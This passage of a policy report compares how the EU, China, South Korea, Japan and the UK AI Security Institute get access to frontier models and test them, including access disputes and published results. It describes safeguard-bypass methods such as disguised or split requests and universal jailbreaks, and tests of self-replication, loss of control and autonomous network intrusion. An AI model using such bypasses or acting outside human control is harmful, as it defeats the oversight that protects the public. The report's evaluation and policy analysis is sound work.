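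The US government can also limit the EU's access to models. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the Commission responded that such controls should not discriminate against allies (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A company would be in a difficult position if the EU ordered it to hand over a model that its own government had forbidden it to export, and the AI Act gives the EU no way to overrule that government.

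### Staff, money and outside help

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the Office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all 38 worked on frontier models, the number of staff doing so would roughly double. But the Office also supervises AI products whose maker built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

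Outside contractors add some capacity. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A report by the policy think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit that Virkkunen described.

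### Is the threat enough?

Critics say that the Office has strong powers but is too slow and too small to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The late appointment of the panel and the wait for Mythos support that view. Four months without a fine is weaker evidence, because under the Digital Services Act the Commission opened its first case against a large platform within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

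Christoph argues that those early cases nonetheless made platforms take the rules more seriously. The threat of enforcement could work the same way here, and there are some signs that it is. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) advised providers to complete their documents and decide in advance who would handle a demand for access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents before the Office compelled them to, but both companies had just admitted to serious security failures and had other reasons to appear cooperative. It would be better evidence if a company had delayed a release or repeated a test because the Office objected, but no such case is public.

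More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Office still relies partly on providers' own definitions of what is safe, and that companies do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make companies easier to compare without telling them what to decide. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they could watch companies make these choices. Placing three people at each of five companies would take up more than a third of a 40-person unit.

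## What do China, South Korea and Japan require before or after release?

Since at least 2024, Chinese officials have tested models before public launch by asking them questions, while the European Commission has yet to announce a test of its own. South Korea requires the developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves, and Japan relies on advice.

### China: a filing that works like a licence

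The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Under Article 17, providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Measures have no compute threshold, so even a small chatbot with a public audience has to file. Article 2 exempts a company that develops or uses a powerful model without offering it to the public.

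The text of Article 17 does not appear to require approval before release, because it borrows its filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, added a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed this second procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

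A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first, which is largely a formality. If its service is open to the public, it then submits its own security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the provincial CAC office test accounts so officials can test the model before launch. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes through several rounds. The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices test models themselves, others said these offices only forward documents to the central CAC, and some said the CAC hires outside agencies.

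Scholars have also disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register, and Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators ran a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail because it can always fix the model and reapply, but it still can't launch while it keeps reapplying.

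The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 988 by 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. That is an average of 38 more a month. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up. Even with the work spread across the provinces, few of these models can have received the weeks of attention a thorough capability evaluation takes.

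The regulator can still intervene after launch. Article 19 obliges providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service, and have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The public sees very little of this. The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed attempts. Outsiders can learn more from Chinese models with published weights, which foreign institutes such as CAISI have tested.

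### What the Chinese tests measure

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to test a service. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The standard is recommended rather than binding, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The model has to pass three tests:

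| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The largest question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. It must update all three banks at least once a month.

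Developers run these tests themselves or hire an agency. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the May 2024 draft, reported that almost no developers had hired one. The authorities then run their own tests through the accounts they receive. They have not published their questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the priority. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial offices often expect better results than the standard requires. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

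A pass mark of this kind suits content moderation, where the regulator wants to know how often a service produces something forbidden. It is less reassuring when a single answer could do great harm. Suppose a model answers 5% of the requests it should refuse, the highest rate that passes, and each attempt is independent. Someone who words a request in 20 different ways then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer.

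Bit Wise found that the draft's question tests did not require anyone to word questions to get past safeguards, as real attackers do. In an interview described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming (adversarial testing) and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

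The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. A question about explosives might come under terrorism or national security, but the test would show only whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not how much information it could provide. The omission looks deliberate, because the national standard is based on a February 2024 technical document but dropped its passage on such dangers. That passage told developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological and chemical weapons, although it gave no details.

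### Moves towards testing for dangerous capabilities

These dangers have since become more prominent in Chinese policy documents. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle of governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought that version might become a foundation for later policy because leading state-linked technical bodies, laboratories and companies had contributed to it. A third version followed in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

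These frameworks describe risks but do not require companies to pass tests for them. Guidelines from May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are more specific. They call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

The clearest change in testing came in February 2026, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark. AI Safety in China described the update as the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet, with much more attention to frontier risks. China therefore has a state-backed tester that looks for some of the same dangers as the British institute. But the national standard's tests do not include CAICT's benchmark, so a developer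 can meet the standard without it.

Another state-led benchmark, announced in July, addresses more ordinary problems such as data leaks and false statements (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

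New legislation could change this. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Standards that covered the whole life cycle would apply during development, when the Interim Measures do not yet apply. Wang did not say whether the standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities. China still had no dedicated national AI law, and the same agency had already promised in July to speed up work on one, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported.

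### South Korea: self-assessment above a very high threshold

South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the domestic market or users. Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. The implementing rules also consider how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are, so crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger the duties.

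The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. This duty is broad enough to cover biological weapons or loss of control, but the Act does not name those risks or prescribe a test for them. The company evaluates the system itself and does not need the minister's approval before release.

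If the ministry suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand documents, inspect a company's premises and records, and order the company to stop or correct the violation. Unlike the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Act does not explicitly give the regulator a right to test the model. A company that neglects its safety duties risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it does not plan to impose fines before late January 2027.

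South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The Act gives it a legal basis and tasks that include studying AI risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with institutes abroad, but not the right to demand a model. The ministry has the legal powers, so the quality of oversight will depend on how closely it works with the institute, which has the testing expertise. The public may not learn much about the results, because Article 32 requires companies to report to the minister but not to publish.

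### Japan: evaluation by invitation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to draw up a national plan. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. It has no compute threshold, and a developer does not have to test a model, notify anyone or wait for permission before release.

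If AI harms people's rights, Article 16 lets the government study the case and give companies guidance and advice. Officials cannot use this Act to order a developer to withdraw or change a model. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI companies.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 within a government-backed information technology agency, develops evaluation methods and gives advice. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red-teaming, which China's rules do not routinely require. Companies may follow the guides, use their own methods or do neither. The institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The Act does not require developers to publish test results.

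This approach avoids delaying useful products, and a company may be more open with an adviser than with an authority that can punish it. But the government has no legal remedy if the developer of a dangerous model declines to cooperate.

### Mandatory tests can miss the main danger

Of the three countries, only China requires a developer to satisfy officials before offering a chatbot to the public. A model with exceptional hacking skills could still pass all three tests in the Chinese standard, because none of the questions measures those skills. South Korea's legal duty covers a wider range of risks but leaves the testing to the company. Japan has published methods, but their use is voluntary.

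Bit Wise suggested that China's filing system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks, since officials already have access to models and can block a launch. Officials would need helpful-only versions of the models and time to elicit their capabilities, as well as new test questions, because a test account gives access only to the finished service. They would still miss any model that a company kept for its own use, because a company has to file only when it offers a service to the public.

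## How does the UK's AI Security Institute get access to models and test them?

No British law requires developers to test frontier models or to let the government test them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers' agreement, as Japan's institute does. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The leading companies have voluntarily let its staff test models before release, although the US government interrupted that access in September 2026.

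### A directorate without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate, or division, of a government department. Parliament did not create it by law, and ministers can reshape it without asking Parliament, as they did when they renamed it in 2025. AISI can't make a company hand over a model or report an incident, and it can't block a release or impose a fine. It still lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent, but by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held his post in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

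The latest official spending figures do not give AISI's share separately. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many as the EU AI Office's safety unit. Some previously held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute pays less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). To attract recruits, it advertises large computing resources, priority access to the best models and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". Losing access to models for a long time would therefore also make hiring harder.

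Staff the institute recruits from AI companies know how developers work, but they may also want to go back. MPs have already objected to someone holding both public and industry roles elsewhere in government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

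### How the institute gets a model

The government and the companies never put a clear, general promise of access in writing. According to Wired-Gov, the Commons science committee said in 2024 that developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to submit new models to the institute. The published summary of the summit was vaguer and was not binding. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute never received some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused access.

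AISI deals with companies one at a time. For example, it has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such a memorandum records what the two sides intend to do and is not normally legally binding.

To be useful for testing, an agreement must specify which version of the model the testers get, how long they have before release, whether they can see the company's own results, and what they may publish. Little of this is public, so an outsider comparing two test results may not know whether one team had a month with a helpful-only model and the other a week with the ordinary version.

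Companies have reasons to cooperate. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge that companies cannot easily obtain. For instance, a biologist with security clearance may recognise that a model's answer supplies a step would-be attackers have been missing. Companies also learn about weaknesses before their customers or enemies find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations.

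AISI needs no such agreement to test models with published weights. It has compared the hacking skills of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company agrees to an evaluation six weeks before it plans to release a model. It gives AISI's testers a secure connection to a near-final version and keeps the weights on its own computers. The testers also ask for a helpful-only version.

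The testers then decide where the new model is most likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, because six weeks is too short to study everything in depth. AISI concentrates on dangers to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act outside human control. It has also run large experiments on how AI persuades people. In 2024 the institute listed four techniques for testing models: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, studies of human uplift, and tests of AI agents.

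Automated tests are the cheapest and usually a sensible place to start. Some are questions with known answers, and others are small practical problems, such as breaking into a test computer to find a hidden string of text. A program can check the string, so nobody has to mark the attempt.

The testers run each problem several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a report that gives the average success rate without the number of attempts can make the model look safer than it is.

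Experts then assess answers that a program cannot mark. A microbiologist might ask the helpful-only model for advice on a difficult procedure, follow up as a real user would, and note where the advice would fail in a laboratory. Other specialists attack the safeguards on the ordinary version. They try disguising a dangerous request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and if a method works, they check whether it also works on other subjects. The results depend on the testers' skill, so a failed attack is weaker evidence about the safeguards than a successful one.

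In the longest tests, the model gets tools and a goal and works alone. In a "cyber range", a simulated computer network, it might have to find a weak point, steal a password, move from one machine to another and reach protected data. The testers record how far each model gets, because one that stops at step 25 of a 30-step attack would need much less human help to complete a real attack than one that stops at step 3. They also record how much computation they allowed, because a model that ran out might have gone further with more.

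A human uplift study could show whether the model helps people, but it needs volunteers and often takes longer than a release schedule allows. The institute can run one separately and use the result to interpret later automated scores.

AISI then reports to the developer. If testers have broken a safeguard, it helps to report the exact method and the conditions under which it works, so that the company can fix the fault and the testers can try again. The company still decides whether to release the model. If AISI considers the model dangerous and the company disagrees, officials can warn ministers, but ministers have no specific power to stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this lack of power among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

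Test results are published at the end of the process, if at all. Keeping them secret protects the tests and keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also lets a company avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot always tell why results were withheld.

### Inspect, the institute's testing software

AISI runs automated and agent tests with Inspect, software that it wrote and released free of charge in 2024. Anyone can read, use and change the code. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

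- a dataset, which contains the questions or tasks and, where possible, the correct answers;
- a solver, which determines how the model works on each task, for example by answering once or by using tools over many steps;
- a scorer, which compares the result with the correct answer or asks another model to grade it.

Because these parts are separate, a tester can change one without rewriting the others. A tester who suspects that a low score reflects poor elicitation can keep the dataset and scorer but switch to a solver that gives the model better tools. If the score rises sharply, the first test understated what the model could do. Inspect can also run an agent inside a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, and it logs the agent's messages and actions to help testers find out why an agent failed.

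Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, companies and private testers, which would save new testing firms the cost of building their own. A common tool makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but it doesn't fix badly chosen questions.

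AISI also shares its engineering methods. According to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), AISI presented a new "Engineering Playbook" in Seoul in July to the international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States.

### The withheld models of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico could not get a comment from Anthropic, nor Bloomberg one from OpenAI, and neither outlet received a reply from the White House.

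A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before giving partners the models. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government has an interest in fixing its own computers first. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was fairly new, because AISI had tested American models before release in earlier years, and the two countries had agreed in 2024 to share access.

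Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. "Declined" may overstate the company's responsibility, since it was dealing with a request from its own government.

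AISI could still test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it would have lost the chance to find faults before the public did. Even a short American review could use up most of the available time, leaving AISI able to run only its existing tests.

The dispute ended in October, at least for now. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK.

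Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption had begun earlier for Mythos 5.1. Most of what the public knows about either decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The administration restored its permission, but AISI did not gain a right to the models, and a future White House request could interrupt its access again.

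### Should Parliament give the institute legal powers?

British ministers have preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This approach suits a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can assess for the job it does, but it suits a frontier model less well, because the ability to plan a cyberattack is not specific to any one industry and may be dangerous before anyone has built a product on the model.

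Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering new legal requirements. The same month a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also reported on AI regulation that month, but it focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. A law focused on those issues would not necessarily give AISI access to an unreleased model.

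On 18 November, the business committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access, disclose incidents, or act when their own assessment differs from the government's. The gaps it identified include the lack of powers to require access or halt a release, weak controls on models that companies use internally, and the absence of compulsory incident reporting. It recommended targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

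AISI had been more cautious a month earlier, when it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It proposed to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. That leaves room for a law, since legislators often turn established standards into requirements. AISI also had good reason not to sound like a regulator, because, according to the Telegraph, it had regained access to American models only the day before the paper was published.

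### The directors' letter and the Manchester Compact

By late November the institute's leaders were expressing much more concern in public. On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

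Their main concern was AI that builds better AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents already write code and run experiments for their developers, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI took over all of this work, each generation could build the next without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months", although the primer notes that progress could slow down or speed up.

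AISI concentrates on tests before release, but a company can use a new model for research months before offering it to customers. By the time AISI sees the model, it may already have helped to build its successor. AISI likewise warned in its October statement that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. To track these risks, the institute would need information about what companies do internally, as well as early access to the products they intend to sell.

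Burnham responded with a plan for international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
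- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it. He also created and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

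A practical argument for that order is that an agreement including the American and Chinese governments could reach developers that a British law could not. As the business committee acknowledges, companies in those two countries develop most frontier models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But G20 members would have to agree on what independent checks involve, and the leaders' summit is not until November 2027. Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait until then to act.

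Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made further voluntary promises in early December by signing the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles came out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland and were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations. They commit developers to a "human-centred approach", which is much less specific than a promise to submit a model six weeks before release.

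### The case for consent, and its limits

AISI was able to start work quickly because it relied on developers' consent. The government did not have to define a frontier model in law or settle who could appeal against a demand for access. AISI can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for Parliament to amend an act.

As in Japan, the lack of penalties may also encourage candour. An engineer might explain why an internal test failed, or show a visitor an unfinished safeguard, knowing that the conversation will not be used to justify a fine. If AISI had legal powers, companies might send every exchange through lawyers. The institute could also attract different staff, since a researcher who likes breaking safeguards may not enjoy preparing enforcement cases. These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and a law could give enforcement to a separate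 regulator and leave AISI to do research.

AISI needs a company's consent to test its models, and the companies most worth examining may be the ones that refuse. Testers could also soften their reports to protect their access. The directors' letter shows that AISI's leaders are willing to publish bleak conclusions about AI safety in general, but criticising one company's product shortly before its launch would put that access at greater risk.

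Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. It could help private British testing firms become trusted suppliers, or develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think the institute could also act as an honest broker between them. These roles would keep the institute useful if access ended again, but the government would not learn from them what an unreleased model could do.

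A British access law would not have solved the whole problem in September either. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a law that applied to models on sale in Britain might not have covered it. A broader law could have left Anthropic with contradictory instructions from the British and American governments, and the American instructions would probably have prevailed. Legal powers would help more with a company that sells its models in Britain but prefers not to have them tested. They could also require developers to report incidents, which early access does not guarantee.

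## What have government tests found, and what changed because of them?

The British and American institutes published their first joint results in November and December 2024, from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date. AISI now mainly publishes what the strongest models can do and how well their safeguards hold, while CAISI's published evaluations since 2025 mostly measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

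### Two years of results in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from more than 30 systems that the institute had studied since November 2023. AISI had not published a second edition by late October 2026. The report was meant to measure how fast capabilities were changing, so it does not rank companies or models. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model.

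In biology and chemistry, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions per subject and gave them to people with PhDs, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

One human uplift study gives more direct evidence of danger. Non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out, but AISI also reports that novices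 with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

Models' cyber skills also improved quickly. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later the best models completed 50%, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task at the level of an expert with ten years' experience. On 11 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the top success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. These tests were simpler than copying itself would be in practice, and models did worst on the last stages, such as keeping access to a computer they had obtained.

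AISI thinks its tests generally understate what models can do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points.

### Safeguards: a weakness in every system

AISI also poses as an attacker and looks for "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

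The best safeguards became harder to break. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. But companies had defended biology better than other subjects, and widely available methods still broke the safeguards of some recent systems. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted, so more capable models were not reliably safer. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

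The seven-hour figure may already be out of date. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Much less is public about repairs. AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, and it credits the stronger defences partly to companies repairing universal jailbreaks faster. It does not say how many weaknesses it found in the systems covered by the Trends Report, or how many of them the companies fixed. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights are published), the developer cannot repair their copies. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

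### Hacking a weakly defended network

AISI's most striking results of 2026 concern cyberattacks. In April it announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has weak defences, and its designers deliberately left a route through it.

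OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site. GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest separate cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but the difference is too small to be much evidence of which model is better at hacking. At the end of April, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported in May that one had.

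By July, four publicly released closed-weight models (whose developers keep the weights private) had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best model succeeded in seven of its ten attempts, and the second best in six.

AISI revised its forecasts as these results came in. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). This change raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster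 trend.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which it expected to last for some time. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Nobody planted an attack route this time, so a model had to find its own way into a better-defended network without human help.

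AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The institute had tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but is not typical of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks.

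The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no passwords but effectively started with a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

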